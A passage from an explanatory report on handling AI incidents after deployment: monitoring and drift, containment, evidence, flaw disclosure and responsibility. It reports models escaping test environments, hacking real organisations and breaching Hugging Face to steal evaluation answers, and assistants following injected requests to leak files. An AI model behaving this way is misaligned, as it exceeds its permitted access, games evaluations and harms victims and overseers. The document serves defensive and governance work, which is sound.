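Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where an organisation must catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate corrects for the auditor's known errors:

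share of bad logs = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If an auditor catches 80% of bad logs, wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and flags 8% of all logs, then about 4% of the logs are bad. This method of estimating stops working when misbehaviour is very rare. If 10 logs in a million were bad, the auditor would flag 5.00075% of logs, compared with 5% if none were bad, and nobody knows a false-alarm rate precisely enough to detect that difference.

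### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or surroundings that makes earlier tests less informative. An operator can detect some drift without knowing whether any of the system's answers were right. Suppose that in a normal week, 120 of the accountancy assistant's 1,000 tasks are outside requests for documents. With only chance variation, the number would usually fall between about 100 and 140. If it reaches 190, the inputs have changed. The cause may be harmless, such as a tax deadline, but the assistant is now handling more requests of a kind that the practice may have tested only lightly.

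Monitoring that compares each week with the one before can miss gradual change. If requests for help with taxes grow by 2% a week, an alarm for weekly changes above 10% will never sound, although the number nearly triples in a year. Comparing each week with a fixed reference period catches this growth, but it also sets off an alarm every tax season.

Participants in NIST's workshops wanted agreed thresholds for when a deviation should lead to a review. Setting a threshold for each measure is not enough, because false alarms add up across measures. An operator who tracks 50 measures, each with a 1% daily chance of a false alarm, will get one about every two days.

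A change in inputs shows only that performance may have changed. To find out whether it has, the operator needs ground truth, meaning correct answers to compare with the system's. Rao and colleagues cite research describing these as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. If the assistant estimates a client's tax bill in May and the tax office confirms the amount the next January, a fault could affect eight months of estimates before anyone can check the first one. The operator may never learn that a file went to the wrong person, because the recipient may not report it.

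In the meantime, an accountant can check a random sample of estimates by hand. If the share of wrong estimates doubles from 2% to 4%, the accountant needs to check about 400 estimates for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. At 50 a week, that takes eight weeks.

The practice could get a faster signal by counting how often employees rewrite the assistant's drafts. But as employees come to trust the assistant, they may rewrite less even while its drafts get worse. One workshop participant called such changes in users "interpretive drift". Integrators can avoid that problem by running fixed daily tests on a hosted model, but these tests cannot reveal a change in what clients ask for.

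### Failures that span several logs

When several suppliers run parts of a system, each has a log of its own part. In the case of the tax file, there might be four:

| Log | What it contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A prompt and a valid request to send an email | Which addresses belong to clients |
| Integrator | A search, an attachment and a reply, all within the permissions | The client's real contact details |
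| File storage supplier | The assistant opened a file it may open | Why it did so |
| Mail supplier | The practice sent an email with an attachment | Whether the recipient should have it |

Every entry looks normal on its own, and the leak is visible only when someone connects the stranger's message to the file and the file to the recipient. Monitoring each component separately therefore has the same weakness as testing each one separately.

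To connect the entries, an investigator needs a task identifier that every component copies into its log. Without one, the investigator has to match entries by time, which is unreliable if the clocks are out of sync or the assistant handles several messages at once. Connecting entries is even harder in systems with many agents. Rao and colleagues cite research arguing that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant.

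According to the same survey, suppliers may also be unable to share activity logs, either because the logs contain personal data that they may not pass on without consent or because sharing would break promises to business customers. An operator is in a better position if it settles access to logs before buying a product.

Operators can instead send every tool call through a single gateway they control and keep their own logs. This works for tools the operator connects. It would not have helped with ShadowLeak, because the agent made its web requests from OpenAI's servers. The gateway also does not record employees' use of AI services through personal accounts.

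### Privacy and cost

A complete record of the assistant's email would include the client's tax file. Someone could then steal the file from the log, and the people who review alerts can read it. Removing names does not fully solve this. Rao and colleagues cite work warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify its user. They also cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which software for detecting personal information missed much of the sensitive material.

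Reporting only aggregates, as Anthropic's tool Clio does for conversations with its models, protects individuals better than detailed monitoring. But Clio's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and detail, and a monthly total would not help the practice stop a single email. A company can instead keep detailed monitoring in-house. This limits who sees the data, though employees may not want their employer to see everything they ask an assistant.

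The practice could also limit how long it keeps records. It might store the sender, recipient, file name and configuration for two years, but delete the contents of messages after a month and let reviewers open them only after an alert. But some faults surface late. If a tax estimate made in May turns out to be wrong in January, the message behind it will be gone. Keeping full records longer for only the riskiest actions would reduce this problem without storing everything. Strict limits can also slow investigations, as Anthropic found in 2025 when its privacy controls slowed the search for its server faults.

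Cost is the other main limit on monitoring. Workshop participants said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, that long agent tasks are especially costly to check, and that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, it had to read about 1,300 agent transcripts, some millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the transcripts, and METR still warned that those models might have made errors it had not caught.

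Routine monitoring can be much cheaper if an expensive model checks only the actions that a cheap one has flagged. Suppose a careful check costs one cent per action and a rough check costs a fiftieth of that. Checking a million actions a day carefully costs $10,000. Checking them all roughly, and then the 10,009 flagged actions carefully, costs about $300. OpenAI's current system works in roughly this way. Its first stage uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A model-based reviewer, two more automated stages and a human response follow. The saving depends on the first stage, because later stages never check the harmful actions that it fails to flag.

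The workshop participants also found it hard to hire or train people who could run such a system, and a small firm may have nobody who can. Such a firm may not need a detector, though. If the accountancy assistant sends ten attachments a day to outside addresses, an employee could check them all before they are sent, which would take about 20 minutes a day.

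## Responding to incidents and reporting flaws

When the accountancy practice learns that its AI assistant has sent a client's tax file to a stranger, it has to decide what to switch off, probably within minutes and with no patch to install.

Brennen notes that it can take weeks to work out why an AI system failed, and recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every system before launch that sets out what happens to it in the meantime. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many organisations have tested plans for ransomware and data theft, but not many have updated them for AI. This is one lawyer's impression, but it fits what practitioners told NIST about monitoring.

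### Options when there is no patch

| Option | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Use of the agent's keys, by the agent or a thief | Data already copied, other keys, and sometimes sessions that are already open |
| Disable a tool | Harm through that tool | The model's weakness, and other tools that can do the same thing |
| Restrict inputs | Text from the blocked source | Other sources, reworded attacks, and text already saved in memory |
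| Restore an earlier configuration | Faults that a recent change introduced | Older weaknesses, and the results of past actions |
| Withdraw the system | New actions by that system | Jobs and accounts it created, and harm already done |

None of these gets the tax file back, so the practice also has to contact the recipient and the client.

The practice's best first step is to stop the assistant from sending replies without review. The assistant could still draft them, and employees would spend about 20 minutes a day checking attachments. The model would still treat strangers' requests as tasks and might attach the wrong file, but a person would see the draft before it was sent.

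Revoking credentials is more urgent if somebody may have stolen a key. It can also take longer than expected, because several programs may share a key and would all stop working without it. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests finding out how long it would take to replace every credential, including those that only software uses.

Blocking the stranger's address is quick, but the same request can come from another address. Blocking all outside mail is a much stronger defense. Neither measure helps if the harmful text is already in the assistant's memory, as with the supplier's false bank details.

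The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, matches containment to the type of system. For systems that keep notes, responders reset the memory and isolate sessions from each other. For systems that search a document collection, they quarantine the suspect source. For agents, they disable tools and tighten authorisation.

For a plain chatbot, the guide's suggestions include filtering inputs and lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. Lowering the temperature seems a poor defense against prompt injection, because if the model's most likely response to a hostile message is to follow it, less randomness makes the model follow it more consistently.

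Restoring an earlier configuration works well when a recent change caused the problem, as with the accountancy practice's new permission or OpenAI's sycophantic update. It does little about a weakness that predates the change.

Even withdrawing a system may not stop everything it started. AI Investigations (2026), a playbook for responders, warns that scheduled tasks, sub-agents, cloud jobs, accounts and deployed code can outlast the agent that created them. Responders therefore need a list of everything the agent could access, and have to check each item.

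Withdrawing a system can also harm people who depend on it. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, recommends preparing a decision tree in advance that sets out what the organisation can isolate without breaking its live service, and the consequences of doing nothing. For the accountancy practice, the tree is short because manual checking costs so little. A company whose agent pays thousands of suppliers would need to know beforehand which payments it can delay.

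### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

Running the system again may not reproduce an AI incident, so the Coalition for Secure AI wants responders to keep the model's original output, the system prompt, the user's prompts, the settings and the records of every outside tool. If the organisation might use the conversation as training data, it also needs to track whether the text reached a training set.

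Some containment steps destroy this evidence. Resetting the assistant's memory deletes the poisoned note that explains the payment. Shutting down a temporary container can delete its files, and restoring old settings may overwrite the ones that caused the leak. The coalition recommends copying the evidence, including the state of any document database and the model's weights, before containment.

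The accountancy practice cannot copy the model's weights because another firm runs it. The practice can save its own settings, mail and assistant notes, record the model version, and ask the integrator and the developer to keep their logs. It should ask on the first day, since a supplier may delete logs on a schedule.

If the harm is continuing, responders should act before copying all the evidence. AI Investigations starts with whether anyone is in physical danger, because safety always takes priority over evidence. If the agent is still deleting, sending or spending, responders should stop it immediately, though the playbook suggests watching for 60 seconds first if they can do so safely. If the harm has stopped, they should deal first with whatever will soon become irreversible, such as a payment about to clear or a deleted-items folder about to empty.

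Watching an agent for a minute before stopping it does little harm if it sends one email a minute, but would have done far more in Summer Yue's inbox, where the agent was deleting mail in bulk. Watching also adds little evidence if the software already logs each action and its source, so good logging removes much of the conflict between stopping an agent quickly and gathering evidence.

Responders can often stop an agent without losing its records by blocking its actions from outside instead of shutting it down. For example, if an organization turns off outgoing mail at the mail server, its email assistant can no longer send anything, but its conversation and notes remain intact. Responders can then pause the assistant and copy these records. With a more capable agent, they should also cut network access, because an agent that finds one route blocked may try another.

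The copied evidence can be dangerous because a log of a prompt injection contains the hostile text, and an AI tool that summarises the log may follow the instructions in it. The coalition suggests running such tools in an isolated environment. Preventing the tool from sending anything out removes one of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

Somebody also needs the authority to act. In the coalition's example, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for that decision, and legal staff advise. That arrangement suits withdrawing a service with many users. For a small step that is easy to reverse, such as switching off unchecked sending, waiting for a lawyer would do more harm than a mistaken shutdown. The coalition also recommends rehearsing with quarterly discussion exercises, which can reveal problems such as nobody on duty having the right password.

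### Restarting with the weakness still there

Responders can restart a system with an ordinary bug once the bug is patched. If the weakness is in how the model works, there may never be a patch, so before restarting, the operator has to show that the system causes no harm when the model fails again.

The accountancy practice could add a rule that a person must approve every attachment to a new address, then test a copy of the assistant with dummy files. If the copy tries to send a file in 18 of 300 requests like the one that caused the leak, and the rule stops all 18, the leak rate for such requests is probably below about 1%.

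There is less evidence about the approval rule, because only 18 of the 300 messages tested it. A rule that missed 15% of forbidden attachments would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 18. The practice could learn more by skipping the model and giving the mail software several hundred forbidden attachments directly.

The coalition recommends restoring service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval. Developers face a similar decision about whether to continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines include investigating incidents of misalignment. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

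### The ten practices of October 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that models had escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. That is a guess, but its wide range suggests that monitoring was too weak to show how many escapes there had been.

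These incidents led to the joint paper by NIST, NSA and CISA, which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. The examples in the last column apply these practices to the accountancy firm and are not the agencies' own.

| Stage | Practices | In the accountancy practice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Limit which folders the assistant can open, and rehearse switching it off |
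| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Raise an alert when a file goes to a new address, and test the alert |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down unwanted activity | Turn off outgoing mail, then copy the notes and logs |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Send similar requests to a test copy |
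| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Tell the client and the integrator, and any authority the law names |

Much of the first practice is ordinary security, such as least privilege and a strict list of permitted network addresses. More unusually, it calls for controls designed on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. A company should therefore treat its own agent somewhat like a skilled intruder, even if nobody has attacked it. The agencies also want organisations to look for ways an agent could persist after a task ends, especially by copying a model's weights or running a model where nobody is watching.

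One suggestion is to discard infrastructure after a single use, where possible. This removes anything an agent has left behind for a later session. It also removes evidence, so the organisation has to copy the logs elsewhere first.

The agencies ask for a written policy that pairs defined scenarios with intended responses, and for software that enforces it automatically. Automatic shutdown avoids the delay of finding someone to decide, but false alarms can trigger it, as with any detector. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives who know the risks to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. The two requests are reasonably compatible if software can stop an agent but only a person can restart it.

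The agencies say organisations should test their controls with both people and AI systems before relying on those controls. Organisations should use AI systems as attackers only where an action outside the test could not harm a critical system, which is a sensible limit given what prompted the paper. The agencies also warn against relying solely on other AI systems to supervise a model under test. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems for this supervision because of the amount of data.

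Another recommendation is to work with independent auditors. Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies do not use established incident response firms. An established firm would know more than METR about collecting evidence from a hacked network, but METR knows more about reading an agent's transcript. Investigating these incidents seems to require both kinds of expertise.

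The agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an assistant attaches a tax file on its own initiative and a rule blocks the message, the practice learns how the next leak might happen without the file getting out. Near-misses are useful partly because there should be more of them than incidents. Until there is an agreed scale, each organisation has to set its own criteria and severity scores, so one company may record a near-miss where another would record a minor incident. The agencies list severity scoring as future work.

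The paper is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though the agencies say it may also suit those that deploy them. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes the paper's emphasis on unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, but the NSA's own announcement (2026) urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices. A small firm with no model weights to guard can still restrict access, rehearse a shutdown and decide whom to call.

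NIST's separate report on incident management, IR 8621, covers the whole field, not just agents under test. It records what participants in the May 2026 workshop said about current practice, existing guidelines and gaps in preparedness. According to NIST, the main work ahead includes updating SP 800-61, its general guide to cybersecurity incident response, and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare. Monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents also need more work. These findings are closer to an agenda than to instructions, so for now responders have to combine SP 800-61 with documents such as the coalition's.

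Slides from the NIST workshop's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to help them learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body. A developer could meet every reporting duty and still leave other developers unaware of a weakness that their models share.

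### Help for affected outsiders

When someone else's AI agent enters a company's systems, the company may have no contract with the agent's developer and may not know that an AI was involved. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the new guidance leaves such victims exposed.

The agencies say organisations should create channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and supply information. Their eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties. The ninth and tenth may help victims indirectly, if a government or a public notice reaches them first.

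Parnes still has a point, because the practices are voluntary and address the organisation that runs the agent. A reporting channel is useful only to a victim who knows which company to contact. In the victim's logs, the agent may look like any other intruder, possibly connecting from a rented cloud server with nothing to show who rents it. The developer has the transcript and can identify the victim more easily than the reverse, so the developer should normally make contact first.

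That message would need to tell the victim when the agent entered, which systems and accounts it used, what it copied or changed, and whether it left anything running. It would also need to include the relevant part of the transcript and confirm what has happened to any copied data. Without these details, the victim may have to replace every credential and rebuild systems that the agent never touched.

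Organisations can prepare for a supplier's internal test breaching their systems. SANS asks whether a company's response plan covers this, including whom to call, what to request and what the company would owe its own customers. A customer can agree the contact and the requests in its contract with the developer. Voluntary guidance offers the least to companies with no connection to the developer, because they have no such contract.

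### Why vulnerability records fit badly

Most incidents expose a weakness that other organisations have too. For ordinary software, the usual warning is an entry in the CVE catalogue, which numbers each publicly known vulnerability. An entry typically names a product, the affected versions and the flaw, and security software can compare it with what an organisation has installed.

A record for the accountancy assistant would be hard to write. Listing every version of the product would alarm customers who had never allowed unchecked sending, but listing only the version that leaked the file might lead customers on other versions to wrongly think they were safe. Fazelnia and colleagues propose listing configurations. Because one supplier may call a setting "auto-reply" and another may call it "autonomous mode", this would help only if suppliers used the same names for the same settings.

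It is also unclear how many CVE records an AI flaw should get. The CVE programme generally gives separate numbers to flaws that a vendor could fix separately. That worked for EchoLeak, because Microsoft could close a particular route by which data could leave Copilot. It works poorly for the tendency of language models to follow instructions in what they read. One number covering all models would never be marked as fixed, but numbering each wording that works as an attack would produce an endless list.

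CVSS severity scores rate attack complexity only as low or high, which leaves no way to record that an attack works in, for example, 12 of 200 attempts.

Accidents may not qualify for a CVE entry, because the CVE programme defines a vulnerability as something that someone can exploit. Nobody exploited anything when Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted her email, but other users needed a warning as much as they would have after an attack.

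A person who finds such a flaw may not know where to report it. Researchers who studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors reported in September 2025 that 36% offered no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Policies usually covered model extraction (copying a model through its answers) and unauthorised access to data, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations.

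The researchers also used the policies to class 46 vendors as actively clarifying how they handle AI flaws, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. They compared the policies with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic papers and found that the policies lagged behind both. A written policy is an imperfect guide to behaviour, since a silent vendor may still respond to an emailed report, and some of these vendors have probably changed their policies since.

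Vendors understandably exclude jailbreaks to avoid receiving thousands of near-identical screenshots, but the exclusion can also rule out serious reports. Someone who finds that the accountancy assistant leaks files could describe the problem as unauthorised access to data, which most policies cover, or as a bad response from the model, which many do not. The vendor's reply might depend on which description the reporter chose.

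### Proposals for disclosing flaws

Security researchers usually report a vulnerability privately, give the vendor time to fix it (often about 90 days), and then publish. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee adapted this practice to AI. They used "flaw" to cover more than security holes. This raises the question of who decides whether an unwelcome behaviour is a flaw, since a vendor can always say that the model was never meant for that use.

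One proposal is for vendors to publish extended model cards, which state what a model is for and what its limits are. People reporting a flaw could then show that the model departed from its documentation. An independent panel would settle disputes, automated checks would help verify reports, and the range of accepted problems could grow as people found new ones.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) describes a public event in August 2024 that tried a related approach. At the event, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and earned money if they showed that the model's documentation needed to change. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports, so the event did not test the independent panel that Cattell and colleagues wanted. It did show that a vendor can respond usefully to a flaw by telling users about it, without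 repairing the model.

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, focused more on getting reports made and delivered. They called for standard report forms, rules of conduct for researchers, and broad disclosure programmes. They also wanted vendors to offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow the rules. They proposed shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it might concern, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

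The two proposals are mostly compatible, but they have different weaknesses. Without an independent judge, a broad programme leaves the vendor to decide what counts. An independent judge is little use if researchers don't report flaws because they fear being sued or having their accounts closed. A vendor's safe harbour also binds only that vendor, so a researcher who tests an integrator's product may need permission from the integrator, the operator and the model's developer.

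Companies have adopted parts of what Longpre and colleagues proposed. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a safeguard across many questions. Two months later OpenAI offered the same amount for one that worked on the biological safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. Both programmes were much narrower than the proposal, because they paid for attacks on a particular safeguard and selected who could take part. The October 2026 practices add reporting channels and public sharing only for incidents, so a researcher who finds a flaw before it has harmed anyone has less to rely on.

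Deciding when to disclose a flaw is harder when no patch is coming. Waiting 90 days makes sense if operators will be safer by the end of the wait. Otherwise, the delay mainly keeps them from restricting a dangerous setting, but immediate publication also informs attackers. A reasonable compromise is to warn affected operators privately as soon as a workable restriction exists, then publish once they have had time to apply it.

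### A sample report

A report on a context-dependent flaw has to let somebody else recreate the context. This one is invented, and concerns the accountancy assistant:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The assistant sends clients' files to outside addresses on request |
| Configuration | Number 14: outside mail on, folder search on, unchecked sending on. Memory empty at the start of each test. Product and model versions, instructions and tool list attached |
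| Input | 200 emails from unknown addresses: 100 mistaken requests and 100 worded as instructions. Full text for the integrator and developer only |
| Attempts and successes | A file left in 12 of 200 attempts: 9 of the mistaken requests and 3 of the instructions |
| Comparison runs | Sending off: no file left, but 13 of 200 drafts had a client's file attached. Folder search off: no file attached in 200 |
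| Permissions needed | The assistant needs all three settings. The sender needs only the practice's email address |
| Harm | One real client's tax file disclosed. Every file in the shared folder is at risk |
| Interim protection | Approval for attachments to new addresses. The assistant tried to send 11 files in 200 attempts, and the rule stopped all 11 |
| Other systems likely affected | Customers with the same three settings. Other products on the same model may be, but remain untested |

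The comparison runs separate the model's part in the flaw from the system's. When sending was turned off, the assistant attached files about as often as before, so the permission did not change what the model tried to do, only whether it succeeded. The developer would want to study the model's tendency to attach files. The integrator can act sooner, by requiring approval by default whenever a customer switches on all three settings.

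The number of attempts matters because a flaw that appears 6% of the time is easy to dismiss. An engineer who tries ten similar emails has about a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs 49 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even with 200 attempts, 12 failures are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%, and the gap between the two kinds of email may be due to chance.

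Outside researchers often can't fill in the configuration fields of a flaw report, because the integrator's instructions and settings are hidden from users. A good form would let researchers leave those fields blank and give a session identifier that the integrator could use to look them up. The integrator's instructions may be confidential and the logs may contain personal data, so the full report should go only to people who need it to investigate.

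Only the integrator can identify exactly who else is exposed. If its records show that 40 of its 900 customers have all three settings on, it can warn those 40 the same day or switch on approval for them. It should do so before anyone publishes even the summary. For many attacks, leaving out the exact wording gives operators some protection, but here an attacker who knows the three settings only needs to write in and ask for a file.

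## Who is responsible: organisational rules, standards and law

An integrator that finds 40 customers with a dangerous combination of settings can warn them the same day, but only if warning customers is somebody's job. When several companies each run part of an AI system, each may assume another is watching for such problems.

### Who knew, who could act and who bore the harm

In the accountancy leak, three companies each held some of the knowledge needed to prevent the harm, and the client had no part in running the system.

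| Party | What it knew | What it could change | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its models sometimes act on strangers' requests | The model's training | Very little |
| Integrator | Which settings the product offers, and which customers use them | Default settings and approval rules | Staff time, perhaps a customer |
| Accountancy practice | The shared folder holds tax files, and it had just allowed unchecked sending | Its own settings | The client's trust, perhaps a legal claim |
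| Client | Nothing about the assistant | Nothing | Privacy, with a risk of fraud |

The integrator could test the model but not inspect its weights or training data, and the practice controlled neither the product nor the model.

A principle from the economics of accident law places the duty to prevent harm on whoever can do so at the lowest cost. Under this principle, the practice is not solely responsible for the leak, although it made the change that led to it. The integrator could have required approval by default for everyone with those three settings, which would cost far less than 40 customers each discovering the danger for themselves. But only the practice knows what is in its folders, so it should still decide what the assistant may open. The developer should tell integrators how often the model follows strangers' requests. The principle is hard to apply to an emergent weakness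 because people may only learn who could have prevented the harm at low cost after it has happened.

One company can also fill all three roles and still harm someone else. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, two models broke out of a test environment through a flaw in another company's software that the company did not know about. They then entered Hugging Face's live systems to steal the hidden answers to the evaluation they were taking.

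OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test, so it knew the most about the risk and was best placed to limit it. The software's maker had not found the flaw, so it could not fix it. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, could defend its own servers but had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. Responsibility is fairly easy to assign here, but incentives are a harder problem because the company in control did not bear the direct harm. That gives it less reason to spend money on prevention unless contracts, law or its reputation make up the difference.

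### A working arrangement inside an organisation

An organisation can start with an inventory of its AI systems. For the accountancy assistant, an entry would list the suppliers, the model version, the configuration number, what the assistant can read, what it can do without approval, and the date of the last test. The permissions are the most important part, because an inventory that recorded only "email assistant" and the supplier's name would have looked the same before and after the dangerous change.

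Purchase records and login systems will reveal many of the tools in use, but not those that staff use through personal accounts. Practitioners also raised this problem with NIST. Banning such tools may only discourage people from mentioning them. A firm will probably get a more complete list if it offers an approved alternative and does not punish people who disclose what they use.

Each system also needs a named owner with authority to change its settings, and a deputy for holidays. In a small practice, the partner responsible for client records is a better choice than the outside IT contractor, who may not know which files are sensitive.

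Risk tiers then determine how much attention each system gets. A simple version for the practice might be:

| Tier | What the system can do | Who may accept the remaining risk | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Work with public material, with a person checking the output | The owner | Yearly |
| Medium | Read confidential files, but not send or change anything unchecked | A partner other than the owner | Every six months |
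| High | Send, pay, delete or change records unchecked | All the partners | Every three months, and before any change |

The tier should depend on how the product is configured, because the same product can be more dangerous in one configuration than in another. The assistant was in the medium tier while employees checked its drafts. Allowing it to send replies itself would have moved it to the high tier, and all the partners would have had to agree first.

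Accepting the remaining risk means deciding to run a system despite a weakness that nobody can fully remove. The partners should record what could go wrong, which configuration they are accepting and when their acceptance expires. Without an expiry date, approval of one version of a product can carry over to every later version without review. The people who accept the risk should be those who will answer to clients if something goes wrong.

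Stopping a system should take less authority than starting it. For example, any employee could be allowed to stop a system from sending messages unchecked, while only the owner could let it resume. This rule would need changing for a system that people depend on for their safety, because stopping it could also do harm.

Supplier contracts have to cover what the practice cannot do alone: notice before the model or product changes, access to logs, and a contact who will help during an incident. The practice's contract is usually with the integrator, so a promise from the developer helps only if the integrator has obtained it and passes it on. If the developer gives the integrator 30 days' notice of a new model, the integrator could promise its customers 20 days and use the other 10 for its own tests. If the developer deletes logs after 30 days, the practice cannot get them on day 45, even if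 it has a right to request them.

Contracts also determine who pays. Suppose the practice pays the integrator €6,000 a year, the contract limits the integrator's liability to one year's fees, and the leak costs €80,000. The practice would bear €74,000 even if the integrator were entirely at fault. A small firm can rarely negotiate such terms, so it may only be able to choose between suppliers or decide which permissions to give the assistant.

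### Scoring weaknesses with CORTEX

An organisation with hundreds of systems needs a finer scale than three tiers to decide which weakness to deal with first. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) proposed a numerical score for this purpose in *CORTEX*. They object that existing frameworks offer no way to compare, for example, a chatbot's invented facts with drift in a recommendation system.

They drew on more than 1,200 past incidents to sort failures into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability gets a likelihood, L, and an impact, I. The method multiplies them and passes the result through an exponential function, U, which gives severe risks extra weight. It then adjusts for five other factors. In outline:

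score = a weighted combination of U(L × I), C, G, T, E and R

C is the sensitivity of the context, G the governance tier, T the technical exposure, E the risk from the deployment environment and R the residual risk. The weights are adjustable.

A simple exponential function of this kind is U(x) = (e^(3x) − 1) / (e^3 − 1), where x is L × I on a scale from 0 to 1. It turns 0.2 into about 0.04 and 0.8 into about 0.53, so a risk four times as large gets about twelve times the score. Replacing the 3 with a larger number would increase that ratio. Whoever chooses the steepness of the curve has to judge how much to fear severe harm, and can't derive that from incident data.

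The last layer of CORTEX deals with uncertainty. It uses Bayesian aggregation to combine an initial estimate with evidence, and Monte Carlo simulation to repeat the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, which shows how much the score could change.

Past incidents are a weak basis for estimating the likelihood of failure, because an incident database counts reported failures but not how often people used each kind of system. Suppose a database contains 60 failures of hiring software and 6 of email agents, but the hiring software made 100 times as many decisions. The agents look safer in the database, but they failed ten times as often per decision.

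The problem is worse for a weakness that nobody has seen. An analyst can place it in the most similar of the 29 groups and borrow that group's likelihood, which is reasonable if the resemblance is close. But EchoLeak needed gaps in several components and would not fit into one group. Without relevant evidence, a Bayesian estimate stays at the analyst's starting value, and a simulation only covers the range of inputs that somebody chose. If that range is a narrow guess, the simulated scores may also be close together and give a false impression of certainty.

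Impact is easier to judge in advance than likelihood. An organisation can see that an assistant with access to every client's tax file could leak any of them, even if no leak has happened yet. CORTEX therefore seems more useful for ranking known weaknesses than for predicting new ones. An organisation using it could add a rule that any system able to send confidential files unchecked stays in the high tier, however low its likelihood score.

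### What the standards ask for after release

The main standards for managing AI risk, the six agencies' guidance on agents and the ten incident practices are all voluntary. They differ in how specifically they address weaknesses that appear after release.

| Instrument | Status | What it asks for after release |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, published in January 2023 | Monitoring, a way to switch the system off, and procedures for previously unknown risks |
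| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary, preliminary draft of December 2025 | Priorities for detecting, responding to and recovering from security incidents |
| NIST control overlays | In development when the Profile draft appeared | Specific security controls for different uses of AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, published in December 2023, with certification available | Monitoring, correction of problems and their causes, and a division of duties among suppliers and customers |
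| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary European standard, published | Security updates where possible, plans for when there are none, and new tests after major updates |

NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its advice on previously unknown risks applies well to weaknesses that appear only in use, but each organisation has to work out its own procedures.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make NIST's advice more concrete for security teams. It is organised around protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Megas and colleagues describe the control overlays as more focused on implementation. The overlays adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which US federal agencies already have to use. The profile and the overlays are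 both about cybersecurity, so they will probably help less with an accident such as the bookkeeper's mistaken request.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it has a process for finding and correcting problems. The certificate is not evidence that a particular product is safe in a particular configuration. Muhammad and colleagues note that the standard contains no technical classification of AI failures, so two certified companies may look for different weaknesses.

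ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard on a British government code of practice. The standard comes closest to addressing weaknesses that have no patch, because ETSI expects developers to plan for security risks that an update cannot remove. ETSI also expects them to help operators evaluate changes to a model, for example by offering a preview.

A contract can make any of these standards binding between two companies, so an integrator that promises to follow the ETSI standard must do so even though no law requires it. The accountancy practice would do better to name the parts it needs in the contract, such as new tests after a major update, than to accept a general statement that the integrator follows the standard.

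### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties among roles similar to this report's developer, integrator and operator. A system's "provider" is the company that sells it under its own name, usually the integrator. The developer is the provider of the model, and the operator is the "deployer". The strictest rules for systems apply only to "high-risk" uses, which include screening job applicants but not answering an accountant's email.

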